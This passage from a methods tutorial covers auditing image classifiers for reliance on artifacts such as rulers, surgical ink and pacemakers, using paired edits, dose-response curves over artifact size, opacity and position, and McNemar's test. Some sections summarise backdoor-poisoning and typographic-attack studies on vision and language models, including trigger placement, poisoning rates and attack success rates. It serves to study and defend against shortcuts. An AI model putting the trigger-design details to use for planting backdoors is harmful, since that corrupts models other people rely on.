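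Unequal gaps in log-odds are good evidence of an interaction only if the edit leaves the lesion visible. Suppose a sticker adds 2 to the log-odds of every image but also hides half of the lesion's evidence. Before the 2 is added, hiding that evidence moves a benign image from −1 to −0.5 and a malignant image from 3 to 1.5. The benign gap is then 2.5 and the malignant gap 0.5, although the classifier gives the sticker the same weight in both images. Covering the same spot with plain skin would show how much of each gap comes from hiding the lesion.

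### Why adding and removing can disagree

In a linear model, the log-odds are $\ell(x) = w \cdot x + b$, where $w$ holds one weight per input value. If inserting the artifact adds the same vector $d$ to any input, it changes the log-odds by $w \cdot d$, and removing the artifact changes them by $-w \cdot d$, whatever else the input contains.

For a single pair of images, one with the artifact and one without, adding and removing it change a deterministic model's output by equal and opposite amounts, because both changes are differences between the same two outputs. But in practice researchers add the artifact to one set of images and remove it from another. The sizes of the two measured effects can then differ, because in a deep network the artifact's effect can depend on the rest of the image.

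Adding and removing an artifact can change predictions by different amounts, partly because another cue in the image can have the same effect as the artifact. For example, dermatologists may both measure and mark a lesion before surgery. Suppose a classifier gives log-odds of −1 for an image with neither a ruler nor ink, and +1 for an image with either or both. Adding a ruler to an image with neither raises the log-odds by 2. Removing the ruler from an image that also has ink changes nothing, so an auditor who only removed rulers from such images would wrongly conclude that rulers don't affect the classifier. Conversely, if a ruler affects the log-odds only when ink is also present, removing it from an image with ink changes them, but adding it to an image without ink does not.

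Skin photographs contain several cues besides the lesion that a classifier can use. *CAMEO* (2026), a paper on augmenting skin images, describes work by Bissoto and colleagues in which classifiers stayed accurate after the lesion was removed from the image. The classifiers probably relied on rulers, ink, hair and frame borders.

An edit can also be incomplete. In *Uncovering and Correcting Shortcut Learning in Machine Learning Models*, Nauta, Walsh and colleagues (2021) erased coloured patches from skin photographs with an inpainting model, which fills a masked region with plausible pixels. Some masks did not quite cover the patch, so the inpainting model could fill the hole with colour from the leftover rim and restore the patch instead of removing it. Nauta and colleagues enlarged the masks to prevent this. An auditor who missed the problem would find a small change on removal and underestimate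 the classifier's reliance on the patch.

An edit can also change features it was not meant to change. In *Testing concept-level audits of melanoma classifiers with diffusion counterfactuals*, the control meant to strengthen pigmentation raised a separate model's score for pigmentation by 3.2 standard deviations, but its score for blue-whitish veil, another sign of melanoma, by 7.2.

Measuring both directions helps to identify such side effects. Suppose the artifact is worth $A$ and the act of editing shifts the score by $E$, whichever way the edit goes. Adding changes the score by $E + A$ and removing changes it by $E - A$, so

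$$A = \frac{\text{change on adding} - \text{change on removing}}{2}, \qquad E = \frac{\text{change on adding} + \text{change on removing}}{2}$$

This assumes that $A$ is the same in both sets of images, but saturation and substitute cues can make it differ. It works best when the changes are small.

### Pacemakers, chest drains, rulers and smiles

*Fast Diffusion-Based Counterfactuals for Shortcut Removal and Generation*, by Nina Weng, Paraskevas Pegios and colleagues at the Technical University of Denmark, measured the effects of both adding and removing an artifact on classifiers with a known degree of bias. For each of four tasks, they built three training sets and trained a ResNet-18 on each. The artifact appeared in 100%, 75% or 50% of the images with the target label, and the 50% set was completely balanced. Their image generator, FastDiME, then removed the artifact from test images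 that had it and added it to those that did not.

The balanced test sets had 388 to 1,728 images each. At 100% association, all four classifiers had an AUC of 0.98 on test images with the same bias as the training set, but only 0.58 to 0.70 on the balanced sets. These classifiers clearly relied on the artifacts, so a good measure should detect this.

The paper's signed difference is the original image's score minus the edited copy's, averaged separately over images with and without the artifact. At 100% association, it was 0.40 for X-rays with a pacemaker and −0.26 for X-rays without one. The signs are opposite because removing a pacemaker lowered the score by 0.40 and adding one raised it by 0.26, so a pacemaker raised the score in both groups. The table below reverses the paper's signs to show the change each edit caused.

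| Task and artifact | Association | Mean absolute change | Change on removing | Change on adding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enlarged heart, pacemaker | 100% | 0.36 | −0.40 | +0.26 |
| | 75% | 0.15 | −0.14 | +0.03 |
| | 50% | 0.12 | +0.01 | +0.02 |
| Collapsed lung, chest drain | 100% | 0.13 | −0.04 | +0.22 |
| | 75% | 0.07 | −0.01 | +0.10 |
| | 50% | 0.03 | +0.01 | +0.02 |
| Malignant lesion, ruler | 100% | 0.19 | −0.15 | +0.20 |
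| | 75% | 0.10 | −0.01 | +0.09 |
| | 50% | 0.09 | +0.04 | +0.03 |
| Age, smile | 100% | 0.32 | −0.36 | +0.27 |
| | 75% | 0.17 | −0.18 | +0.04 |
| | 50% | 0.14 | −0.09 | −0.04 |

The mean absolute change falls as the association weakens in all four tasks, but it stays above zero. For pacemakers it is still 0.12 at 50%, where both signed changes are close to zero. Most of that 0.12 is probably the classifier's reaction to the editing, so 0.12 is a better baseline than 0 for the 0.36 at full association.

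At 50%, adding and removing a ruler both raise the malignancy score slightly, and adding and removing a smile both lower the age score. The formulas above give $A \approx 0$ and $E \approx +0.04$ for the ruler, and $A \approx +0.03$ and $E \approx -0.07$ for the smile. These small shifts therefore seem to come from the image generator, not the artifact. With only a removal test, the 0.09 fall for smiles would have looked like some reliance on smiles in the balanced classifier.

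The strangest result was for chest drains. Adding one raised the score for a collapsed lung by 0.22, but removing one lowered it by only 0.04. Saturation could explain this, since a fall in log-odds from 7 to 4 lowers the probability by less than 0.02. The classifier could also have used a substitute cue, or traces of the tube that the generator left behind. Another possible cause is the labels. Nobody had marked drains in the X-rays of healthy lungs, so Weng and colleagues used another classifier's predictions to identify them, and some of the X-rays it picked may have had no drain to remove. Because the changes are reported only in probability, we can't tell from them which explanation is right.

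The results also cannot fill the rows of the four-cell table, because they are split by whether the image contains the artifact, and both groups mix patients with and without the disease. Weng and Pegios note that their test needs no diagnoses for new images, which is useful to a hospital with a large unlabelled archive. But without diagnoses, the hospital can't tell whether the artifact mostly causes false alarms or hides disease. In their later conference version, they found the same trend with association strength in two newer kinds of network.

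### Surgical ink and false alarms

The 2019 study of surgical ink, *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance*, is an early paired test with results for each class. Its 130 lesions were 107 benign moles and 23 melanomas, and the classifier was a device approved for the European market and trained on more than 120,000 images. The percentages correspond to the following counts:

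| Images | Benign moles recognised | Melanomas recognised | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without ink | 90 of 107 (84.1%) | 22 of 23 (95.7%) | 0.969 |
| With ink | 49 of 107 (45.8%) | 23 of 23 (100%) | 0.922 |
| Cropped to the lesion | 104 of 107 (97.2%) | 23 of 23 (100%) | 0.993 |

With ink, the classifier correctly classified 41 fewer benign moles and one more melanoma. The gain on melanomas could not have been larger, because the classifier had missed only one without ink.

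The AUC helps to show whether this imbalance is only a ceiling effect. If ink had raised every lesion's log-odds equally, the AUC would have stayed the same, however close the melanomas were to a probability of 1. It fell from 0.969 to 0.922, so the shifts must have differed between lesions, and some moles must have scored higher than melanomas they had previously scored below. Ink may matter more on harmless-looking lesions, or its effect may vary from picture to picture, since someone drew the marks by hand and photographed each lesion again. The data include only 23 melanomas, too few to distinguish these explanations.

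The Heidelberg group suggested that ink was common in the melanoma images used for training, but did not show this from the training data. Ink does appear in public collections such as ISIC 2019, where *Toward Artifact-Free Dermoscopy* (2026) outlined the marks by hand. They are black, purple, green, red or blue, and some are on the lesion itself. *Testing concept-level audits of melanoma classifiers with diffusion counterfactuals* cites a study of seven visual artifacts which concluded that current correction methods do not remove this kind of bias.

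Black frames have a similar effect. Mikołajczyk and colleagues found that adding one switched 197 of their 884 lesions to malignant. In the data for *Targeted Data Augmentation for bias mitigation* (2023), about 26% of malignant images had frames but only 5% of benign ones. By the same likelihood-ratio calculation as for rulers, this association justifies a shift of about 1.9 in log-odds, enough to flip a benign prediction if the predicted probability of malignancy was above about 0.13. In the experiments, almost all samples switched from benign to malignant, so the networks probably gave frames more weight than the association justified. Inserting frames at random during training greatly reduced the switching.

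The attacked class of an artifact can differ between collections. The same paper describes rulers as more common with benign lesions, and *The (de)biasing effect of GAN-based augmentation methods on skin lesion images* found that adding them usually switched predictions from malignant to benign. But Nauta and colleagues cite evidence that rulers appear more often with malignant lesions in their data. Researchers therefore need to check the training data before deciding which row of the table is the attacked class.

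### Coloured patches and missed cancers

Nauta and colleagues studied colour calibration charts, which look like bright elliptical patches and push predictions towards benign. They used 2,506 malignant and 19,298 benign images from the ISIC archive. The charts appeared in 46% of the benign images and none of the malignant ones. The team trained a VGG16 on 80% of the images and classified a lesion as malignant if its predicted probability of malignancy exceeded 0.4.

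No malignant image had a patch to remove, so they removed patches from benign test images and inserted patches into malignant ones. They discarded the malignant images in which the inserted patch overlapped the lesion, which left 361 of 492. They repeated both tests on a second classifier, which they retrained after inpainting the patches in the training images.

| Classifier | Edit | Mean absolute change in probability | Predictions that crossed the threshold | Accuracy on that class |
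|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Patch removed, benign | 0.268 | 21.1% | 99.9% → 78.8% |
| Original | Patch added, malignant | 0.462 | 69.5% | 88.6% → 19.1% |
| Retrained | Patch removed, benign | 0.044 | 0.6% | 99.9% → 99.3% |
| Retrained | Patch added, malignant | 0.206 | 33.5% | 83.9% → 51.2% |

The original classifier's predictions shifted towards malignant for 99.7% of the benign images when their patch was removed, and towards benign for 98.9% of the malignant images when a patch was added. Both shifts are in the direction expected if the classifier relies on patches.

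The 69.5% must be a share of all 361 malignant images, because accuracy on them fell by exactly 69.5 points. The paper describes it as a share of only the malignant images that the classifier first got right, but the predictions for about 78% of those changed to benign.

The larger change on adding does not show that adding had the stronger effect on the model, because the order in the table could be reversed in log-odds. For illustration, using roughly the average changes, a benign image that goes from 0.01 to 0.28 when its patch is removed gains about 3.7 in log-odds, while a malignant image that goes from 0.75 to 0.29 when a patch is added loses about 2.0.

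These data also show that comparing different images can overstate the effect of an artifact. The original classifier recognised 99.9% of the benign images with a patch and 53.7% of those without one, a difference of 46 points. Removing the patches lowered accuracy by only 21 points, to 78.8%. The other 25 points come from the images themselves, because benign lesions photographed with a patch were apparently easier to recognise as benign even with the patch removed.

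Nauta and colleagues tested the effect of inpainting by filling random regions in images that had no patch. The probability of malignancy mostly stayed the same, with a slight tendency to fall. Removing patches raised the probability, so inpainting does not explain that increase.

The retrained classifier passes the removal test but fails the insertion test, so testing removal alone would have made the repair look complete. Its training images contained no intact patches, yet inserting one still changed the prediction to benign for a third of the malignant images. To check whether the patch was covering useful skin, Nauta and colleagues filled the same region with artificial skin instead. The large drops disappeared, so the patch itself was responsible. They suspect that the classifier reacts unpredictably to objects absent from its training images. It is also possible that inpainting left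 faint traces of patches in the benign training images, from which the classifier learned a weaker version of the shortcut.

### The cost of the two errors

*Characterizing Malignant Melanoma Clinically Resembling Seborrheic Keratosis Using Deep Knowledge Transfer* (Spyridonos, Gaitanis and colleagues, 2021) describes needless excisions as the result of false alarms, and delayed diagnosis and poor management as the risk of missed cancers. A missed cancer is usually worse for the patient, and it is also harder to discover. A false alarm normally leads to a biopsy, which corrects it, but nobody biopsies a lesion that everyone believes is benign. An artifact like the coloured patch could therefore hide melanomas for a long time before anyone noticed a pattern.

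The harm a shortcut does also depends on how common the disease is. In the skin example, adding the ruler causes false alarms in another 14.5% of benign images and leads the classifier to detect another 14% of the melanomas. At a clinic where 20 of every 1,000 lesions are melanomas, that means 142 extra false alarms and about 3 more melanomas detected. An artifact with the opposite effect would prevent 142 false alarms and cause the classifier to miss about 3 more melanomas. The two effects balance only if a missed melanoma is about 50 times as bad as a false alarm. In the original 1,000 images, a fifth of which are malignant, they balance if it is about 4 times as bad.

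## Effect of the artifact's size, opacity and position

The flip rate for rulers depends on the size, opacity and position of the ruler the researchers insert. A classifier may call a benign lesion malignant when a large black ruler lies across the top of the photograph, but benign when the ruler is small, faint or elsewhere. One edited copy per image tests only one such combination.

A dose-response experiment tests many. Researchers keep the input fixed, change one property of the artifact in steps, and run the classifier at every step. Let $x_d$ be the copy with the artifact at dose $d$, where 0 means no artifact and 1 means the strongest setting. Each step gives a paired gap,

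$$\Delta(d) = \ell(x_d) - \ell(x_0)$$

and a decision, which either matches the decision on $x_0$ or differs from it. The smallest dose at which the decision changes is that input's flip threshold.

### The blending formula

Opacity is the easiest property to vary smoothly. Anders and colleagues insert an artifact into an image with the formula

$$h(x) = \mathrm{diag}(a)\,x + (1 - \mathrm{diag}(a))\,z$$

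Here $x$ holds the pixel values of the original image, $z$ holds those of the artifact, and $a$ holds a number between 0 and 1 for each pixel value. Multiplying by $\mathrm{diag}(a)$ means multiplying entry by entry. The coefficient $a$ weights the original image, so the opacity of the artifact is $1-a$. The artifact is invisible at $a=1$ and fully opaque at $a=0$.

Backdoor papers usually apply the coefficient to the artifact instead of the original input. In *Variance-Based Defense Against Blended Backdoor Attacks* (2025), $\alpha$ multiplies the trigger, and a separate mask marks the pixels it covers. An $\alpha$ of 0.2 there means a faint trigger, while an $a$ of 0.2 in the formula above means an artifact that is 80% opaque.

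Subtracting $x$ from both sides shows what the edit does to each pixel:

$$h(x) - x = (1 - \mathrm{diag}(a))(z - x)$$

Adding an artifact changes each pixel by the opacity times the difference between the artifact and whatever lies under it. A white ruler at 50% opacity therefore changes a photograph of dark skin more than one of pale skin. If the log-odds are a weighted sum of the pixel values, the paired gap is also proportional to the opacity. In a deep network, the gap can grow faster or slower than the opacity.

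### From shifts to flips

Suppose a ruler raises the log-odds of malignancy by 3 times its opacity, and the classifier labels an image malignant once its log-odds reach 0. Four benign images have different log-odds without the ruler.

| Log-odds without the ruler | Opacity needed to reach 0 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.17 | Flips |
| −1.5 | 0.50 | Flips |
| −2.5 | 0.83 | Flips |
| −4.0 | 1.33 | Never flips |

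The flip rate is 0 below an opacity of 0.17, 25% from there to 0.50, 50% up to 0.83 and 75% beyond that. At every dose it equals the share of inputs whose flip threshold is at or below that dose:

$$D(d) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\left[d_i^{*} \leq d\right]$$

where $d_i^{*}$ is the flip threshold of input $i$ and the $n$ inputs all start outside the attacked class. This holds if each input's shift grows steadily with the dose, because an input that has flipped then stays flipped.

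The two curves can have quite different shapes. Suppose the ruler still adds 3 times its opacity to the log-odds, and 1,000 benign images have normally distributed log-odds with a mean of −1.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5. About 16% of them flip at an opacity of 0.33, 50% at 0.50 and 84% at 0.67. The flip curve is S-shaped because the images start at different log-odds, even though the model's response is a straight line. A sudden rise in the flip rate is therefore no evidence of a sudden change in the model's response to the ruler.

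Like the flip rate, a flip threshold depends on the starting score as well as the shift. An image that starts at −3 and gains 6 per unit of opacity flips at an opacity of 0.50, as does one that starts at −1.5 and gains 3, but their gap curves differ. Inputs that flip at very low doses are worth a closer look because they may belong to a group that the average hides.

A grid with steps of 0.2 locates each threshold only to within 0.2. If the shift grows steadily with dose, researchers can check that the input flips at full dose and then repeatedly halve the interval, which locates the threshold to within 0.01 in seven more runs. Inputs that never flip have no threshold, so reporting the median threshold and the share of inputs that never flip is better than reporting an average.

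### Words printed on photographs

Some of the most detailed measured curves come from typographic attacks, in which a misleading word written in a picture leads a model that handles both images and text to name the word instead of the object. The word is the artifact, and the class it names is the attacked class. Models probably learn to do this because the text in web pictures often matches the captions they train on.

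In *Unveiling Typographic Deceptions*, Cheng, Xiao and colleagues (2024) printed a wrong class name on 500 photographs and asked two open models, LLaVA-v1.5 and InstructBLIP, to choose the correct object from a list. Both models were right 97.8% of the time without the text. The table shows their accuracy with the text added.

| Font size | LLaVA-v1.5 | InstructBLIP | Opacity | LLaVA-v1.5 | InstructBLIP |
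|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 pixels | 81.2% | 97.6% | 20% | 97.6% | 94.8% |
| 6 pixels | 61.0% | 97.4% | 40% | 86.8% | 88.1% |
| 9 pixels | 47.6% | 94.8% | 60% | 50.8% | 80.8% |
| 12 pixels | 42.6% | 72.8% | 80% | 40.2% | 69.8% |
| 15 pixels | 40.0% | 62.2% | 100% | 39.6% | 61.6% |

The two sweeps end at nearly the same accuracy, which suggests that each held the other property at its strongest setting. The paper's text attributes an 11-point fall to 6-pixel letters and a 16.6-point fall to 20% opacity, but its table lists these falls at 40% opacity and 3-pixel letters, respectively. Because accuracy starts near 98%, almost every changed answer goes from right to wrong, so the fall in accuracy is close to the share of answers that changed.

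### Half-maximum dose, slope and plateau

LLaVA's accuracy falls by 0.2, 11.0, 47.0, 57.6 and 58.2 points at the five opacities, reaching a plateau at about 58 points. The half-maximum dose, the opacity that produces half of this effect, is about 50%. The slope describes how abruptly the effect appears. Between 40% and 60% opacity, LLaVA loses 1.8 points of accuracy for each additional percentage point of opacity.

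A logistic curve summarises all three:

$$F(d) = \frac{P}{1 + e^{-k(d - d_{50})}}$$

$P$ is the plateau, $d_{50}$ the half-maximum dose and $k$ the steepness. The slope at the half-maximum dose is $kP/4$. Setting $P$ to 58.2 and fitting the curve through the measurements at 40% and 60% opacity gives $d_{50} = 0.50$ and $k \approx 14.5$. The formula then predicts falls of 0.7 points at 20% opacity and 57.4 points at 80%, close to the measured 0.2 and 57.6.

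For a gentler curve, the formula doesn't give 0 at dose 0. With $k = 4$ and $d_{50} = 0.5$, it gives 12% of the plateau with no artifact. The alternative $P/(1 + (d_{50}/d)^k)$ starts at 0.

InstructBLIP does not plateau in these data, losing another 8 points between 80% and 100% opacity. Its half-maximum dose of about 62% is therefore relative to the last point measured, so comparing it with LLaVA's 50% means little. Reporting the raw values is safer for such a curve.

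Some curves go down as well as up. Thin and large frames pushed predictions for skin images in opposite directions, so a curve of prediction change against frame width would probably fall below 0 before rising. An artifact much larger than any in the training data may also stop resembling the one the model learned.

An input can flip at one dose and return to its original prediction at a higher one. The share of inputs with a threshold at or below the higher dose is then larger than the flip rate at that dose. If 30 of 100 images flip at 40% opacity and 10 of them flip back at 80%, the flip rate at 80% is 20%, but 30% of the images have thresholds below 80%. Fitting a logistic curve to such data would hide these reversals.

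### Size

The choice of unit matters more for size than for opacity. Enlarging letters from 3 to 15 pixels tall multiplies their height by 5 and their area by about 25, so the same results look steeper when plotted against height than against area.

LLaVA reaches half of its largest loss with letters about 5 pixels in size, but InstructBLIP only at about 11. InstructBLIP barely reacts to letters of 6 pixels or less. A likely reason is that LLaVA-v1.5 uses a version of its image encoder that takes images of 336 by 336 pixels, larger than the standard version takes. A model cannot be misled by letters that its encoder cannot resolve, however strongly it relies on text.

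A larger artifact also covers more of the real evidence. A ruler that grows from the edge of the photograph towards the lesion may first add evidence of malignancy and then hide the lesion. The plain-skin control therefore has to grow with the ruler.

*SCAM* (Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues, 2025) uses this kind of control. Each of its 1,162 photographs shows an everyday object beside a handwritten note with an unrelated word. For the clean copy, the researchers painted over the writing in the colour of the note, so both copies contain the same piece of paper. A third copy has the word in a standard digital font. They tested 99 models that match images to text, asking each to choose between the object and the written word. Accuracy was on average 26 points lower with the handwriting and 36 points lower with the digital text than with the clean copies.

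Average accuracy across the 99 models fell as the area of the note grew. This is weaker evidence than a dose-response experiment, because each photograph has a note of only one size, and photographs with large notes may differ in other ways, such as being taken from closer up. Enlarging the note within each photograph would rule out such differences as the cause.

Among the models that did well on clean images, handwriting misled the average model on 359 photographs. Digital text misled it on 341 of those and 154 others, presumably because regular letters are easier to read. An auditor who pastes in a crisp digital ruler may similarly overstate the effect of the scratched, badly lit rulers in real photographs. Larger models that answer in text showed no such difference on average, and some of them resisted both kinds of text. GPT-4o lost only 2.7 points to the handwriting, while an older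 CLIP model from the same company lost 59.

An artifact's size can also be a cue in itself. In the hand X-rays, enlarging the "L" can change the direction of the shift in the prediction as well as its strength.

### Opacity

A model's detection limit is the lowest opacity at which the paired gap exceeds the gap from an irrelevant edit, such as a faint blank patch. Measuring flips or accuracy can overestimate this limit. Text at 20% opacity barely changed LLaVA's accuracy at naming objects, but it lowered accuracy from 89.5% to 69.5% on 190 questions about colours, where the printed word was a wrong colour. The model could evidently read the faint text, but its confidence in the objects was probably too high for the text to change its answers. The log-odds would have revealed the shift.

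The edit disappears before it reaches the model if the artifact's opacity is too low, because image files normally store each value as a whole number from 0 to 255. If the artifact differs from the skin under it by 75, an opacity below about 0.7% changes the value by less than half a unit, and rounding restores the original image.

An artifact's visibility depends on its contrast with the image as well as its opacity, because both affect how much the pixels change. In Cheng and colleagues' test of font colours, LLaVA named 38.6% of the objects correctly with white text and 58.8% with dark orange text. White text probably stands out more against most photographs. To compare images fairly, one can fix the average pixel change instead of the opacity.

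### Position

Position has no natural order from weak to strong, so it needs a map. Researchers slide the artifact over the image, compute the mean gap at each place and plot the results as a grid. Cheng and colleagues divided each picture into four rows and four columns. LLaVA's accuracy at naming objects was as follows:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 62.2% | 49.2% | 44.8% | 63.2% |
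| Row 2 | 56.8% | 47.2% | 41.6% | 60.2% |
| Row 3 | 54.0% | 43.0% | 39.2% | 58.0% |
| Row 4 | 59.0% | 46.6% | 44.8% | 63.4% |

Text in the two middle columns hurt LLaVA's performance most, while InstructBLIP's results varied little with position, from 62.8% to 70.6%. LLaVA may attend more to the centre, or text there may cover more of the object. A simpler explanation is that some image encoders crop wide images to a square, which would cut off part of the outer columns. An auditor can check this by viewing the image after the model's preprocessing.

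Models that learned an artifact in one fixed place can be far more sensitive to its position. Li, Zhai and colleagues (2020), in *Rethinking the Trigger of Backdoor Attack*, added a 3×3 black and grey square to one corner of training images 32 pixels wide. When the square was in that corner, the attack succeeded on every test image. Moving it by two or three pixels lowered the success rate to below 50%. Mirroring the test image, which puts the square in the opposite corner, lowered it to about 1%, while accuracy on clean images fell by less than one percentage point. An evaluation script that mirrors or crops its images could therefore hide a shortcut.

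A square of this size fits into such a picture in 900 places. If the model responded only when the square was within two pixels of the corner, it would respond in 9 of them, or 1%. A test with random positions would then give a flip rate of about 1%, and a test in the corner nearly 100%. Both rates are correct, and only the map shows why they differ. Testing all 900 positions on 10,000 images takes 9 million predictions, so a coarse grid with extra points around the usual position is more practical.

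Many experiments with planted shortcuts test the artifact only in the position it had during training. Dagaev, Roads and colleagues (2021), in *A Too-Good-to-be-True Prior to Reduce Shortcut Reliance*, drew a line of three coloured pixels in the upper left corner of 30% of the training images, red for one class and blue for the other. The line was in the same corner in the test images. Accuracy fell when the colour indicated the wrong class, which is good evidence that the classifier relied on the line, but the experiment doesn't show whether a red line elsewhere would have had any effect. They also planted faint noise over the whole image, and a position map would be meaningless for that shortcut.

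Sometimes the artifact's position is itself the shortcut. Suhail and Sethi (2025), in *Shortcut Learning Susceptibility in Vision Classifiers*, put a white 4×4 patch in a different position for each class. Moving the patch then changes which class it pushes predictions towards, so the map should record the predicted class at each position as well as the gap. Averaging the gap for one class over all positions would mix pushes towards that class with pushes towards the others.

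Varying an artifact's position in training does not always make a model respond to it everywhere. When Li and colleagues randomly transformed the poisoned training images, for instance by flipping or scaling them, the attack survived such changes at test time. Results for text were more mixed. *A Study of Backdoors in Instruction Fine-tuned Language Models* (2024) added a trigger to 5% of the training texts, all from the positive class of a sentiment dataset. The trigger worked best at the start or end of a text. A trigger that always came after the tenth word in training also worked fairly well elsewhere, but random training positions gave lower success rates and weaker transfer to other positions. With so few poisoned examples, the variety may have made the trigger harder to learn. Researchers should therefore measure the effect at each position even when the training positions varied.

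### Strength in training

The dose at test time depends on how the copy was edited, whereas the strength of the association in training depends on the training data and has at least two parts. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) distinguishes a feature's predictivity, how well it indicates the right answer, from its availability, how easily a model can extract it. A ruler that appears only with melanomas is highly predictive, and a large ruler is more available than a small one.

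Studies that seem to vary the dose of an artifact, such as its size, often vary the training data. Abad, Tajalli and colleagues (2023), in *SoK*, analysed the size, position and colour of backdoor triggers together with the poisoning rate, the share of training images that carry the trigger. *Explainability Matters* (2021) found that enlarging the trigger in the training data of medical image classifiers made attacks more successful. *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World* (2020) found that attacks became less successful when an earring was moved away from the centre of the face, but it trained new models for every location. Its results show which locations are easy to learn from, whereas a position map shows where one trained model responds.

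*Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) varied only how common the artifact was. It added a patch to a growing share of the dog pictures in training and tested every model on ship pictures with the same patch. Accuracy on the patched ships fell as the share grew, and so did accuracy on dogs without the patch, presumably because the models had learned to treat a missing patch as evidence against dogs. The bias levels in the X-ray audit by Xing and colleagues also differ only in how common the artifact is.

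*Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* blended a pattern of random pixels into face photographs and varied its opacity in both the training and the test images of a face recognition model. The table cells give the attack success rate.

| Poisoned training images | Opacity in training | Test opacity 0.1 | Test opacity 0.2 | Test opacity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
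| 115 | 0.1 | 3.4% | 38.5% | 68.9% |
| 1,154 | 0.1 | 44.9% | 95.6% | 100% |
| 115 | 0.2 | 1.8% | 53.7% | 97.4% |
| 1,154 | 0.2 | 14.2% | 93.2% | 100% |

The success rate rises with the test opacity in every row and with the number of poisoned images in every column. For the models trained at an opacity of 0.2, using ten times as many poisoned images raises the success rate by 39 points at a test opacity of 0.2 but by less than 3 points at 0.5. The difference between models is hard to see at a high test opacity, where both look equally dependent on the pattern, and at a very low one, where both look nearly safe. A comparison of models should therefore use the whole curve of success rate against test opacity, or at least an opacity near its middle.

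Training data alone can make a large difference to how accurately a vision-language model classifies images with added text. Westerhoff and colleagues compared ten models with the same architecture, trained by the same team on different collections of images and captions. On the same photographs with handwritten notes, the models' accuracy ranged from 68.4% to 91.8%. One of the weaker models, at 71.2%, was trained on a collection filtered by an older model that was easily misled by text. Westerhoff and colleagues suggest that the filter passed this weakness on, perhaps by favouring pictures that contain the words of their own captions.

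### Testing only the training dose

Testing an artifact only as it appeared in training can understate how much the classifier relies on it. In the table above, the model trained on 115 images at an opacity of 0.2 has a success rate of 53.7% at that opacity, but 97.4% at 0.5. Similarly, a classifier that learned from faint, partly hidden rulers may raise many more false alarms in a clinic that uses bold black ones than a test with rulers like those in training would predict.

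The same test can also overstate the classifier's reliance on the artifact. The square in the corner had a success rate of 100% in the exact position used for training, but less than half that a few pixels away. Natural artifacts rarely have such a fixed position. If rulers appear in other places in a new hospital's images, the training position is the worst case rather than the typical one.

Darkening and brightening an artifact can have unequal effects. The grey pixels in Li and colleagues' square had a value of 128 in training. Darkening them sharply lowered the success rate, but brightening them, even to 255, made no difference. An auditor who tested only brighter versions would have wrongly concluded that the exact shade does not matter.

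A useful grid of artifact sizes, opacities and positions includes the training setting, the settings expected in deployment, and some stronger ones. Testing at the training setting connects the result to what the model learned, and testing at the deployment settings gives the expected harm. Running a separate significance test at each setting raises the chance of a false positive.

### Varying properties together

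Curves that vary one property at a time show its effect only at the chosen values of the others. Suppose adding a ruler shifts the log-odds by 3 times its opacity times its relative size, where 1 is the largest size tested. Halving either the size or the opacity of the largest, fully opaque ruler lowers the shift from 3 to 1.5. Halving both lowers it to 0.75, whereas adding the two separate losses would predict no shift. A shift of 0.75 is enough to flip the prediction for any image whose log-odds without the ruler are between −0.75 and 0.

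The typographic results call for caution because which model seems to depend more on text depends on whether the researchers vary size or opacity. At full opacity with 6-pixel letters, LLaVA loses 36.8 points and InstructBLIP 0.4. At 20% opacity, and apparently at the largest size, LLaVA loses 0.2 points and InstructBLIP 3.0. The effect of text that is both small and faint can't be predicted from either sweep.

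Testing all 400 combinations of five sizes, five opacities and 16 positions on 500 images takes 200,000 predictions, compared with 13,000 for varying each factor separately. A smaller design crosses size with opacity at two positions, one where the model responds most and one well away from the object. At the second position even a large artifact covers no real evidence, so the size curve there shows the effect of the artifact alone.

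## Statistical tests for paired predictions

In the skin example, accuracy on the 1,000 images fell from 87% to 78.2%, but this might not hold for other images. A statistical test starts from a null hypothesis, usually that the ruler makes no difference on average in the population the images came from. The p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if the null hypothesis is true. By convention, researchers call a result significant if the p-value is below 0.05.

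### Why tests for two separate groups are wrong

The usual test for comparing two percentages treats the 1,000 images without the ruler and the 1,000 with it as 2,000 unrelated images, so it ignores the correlation between an image's two copies. That correlation makes the paired comparison more precise. In the skin example, ignoring it raises the standard error (the typical error due to sampling) from 1.2 to 1.7 percentage points.

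With 1,000 images the fall is significant under either test, but with fewer images the choice of test can change whether it is significant. Suppose adding the ruler to 100 images makes 12 correct predictions wrong and 3 wrong predictions correct, so accuracy falls from 87% to 78%. The test for separate groups gives a p-value of 0.09, and the paired test below gives 0.02.

The gain from pairing depends on how strongly the paired outcomes agree. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) compared six language models on the same 1,497 questions. Pairing lowered the standard error of a difference between two models from about 0.016 to 0.013, but 5 of the 15 comparisons were significant with or without it.

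### McNemar's test for decisions

The psychologist Quinn McNemar published the standard test for paired yes-or-no outcomes in 1947. It starts from a table that counts pairs, not images:

| | Correct on $x_1$ | Wrong on $x_1$ |
|---|---|---|
| Correct on $x_0$ | 748 | 122 |
| Wrong on $x_0$ | 34 | 96 |

Only the 156 discordant pairs affect the change in accuracy. If the ruler makes no difference on average, each of them is equally likely to fall in either of the two discordant cells. With $b$ and $c$ for the two discordant counts, the statistic is

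$$\chi^2 = \frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c}$$

which is significant at the 5% level above 3.84. Here it is $88^2/156 = 49.6$.

When testing for shortcut reliance, the predicted class is usually a better outcome than correctness. The same 156 images changed class, 150 to malignant and 6 to benign, which gives a statistic of $144^2/156 = 132.9$. The correctness statistic is lower because gains on malignant images offset losses on benign ones. If about 51% of the images were malignant, accuracy would not change and the correctness statistic would be near 0, but the statistic for the predicted class would still be close to 130.

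The chi-squared formula is an approximation, while the exact version uses the binomial distribution, treating each discordant pair as a fair coin toss. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, illustrate the exact version with 21 children tested for a lung problem before and after a stem cell transplant. Seven children had the problem only afterwards and one only before. The probability of one or fewer heads in eight tosses is $(1+8)/256 = 0.035$, and doubling it to allow for either direction gives 0.070. The approximate formula gives 0.034.

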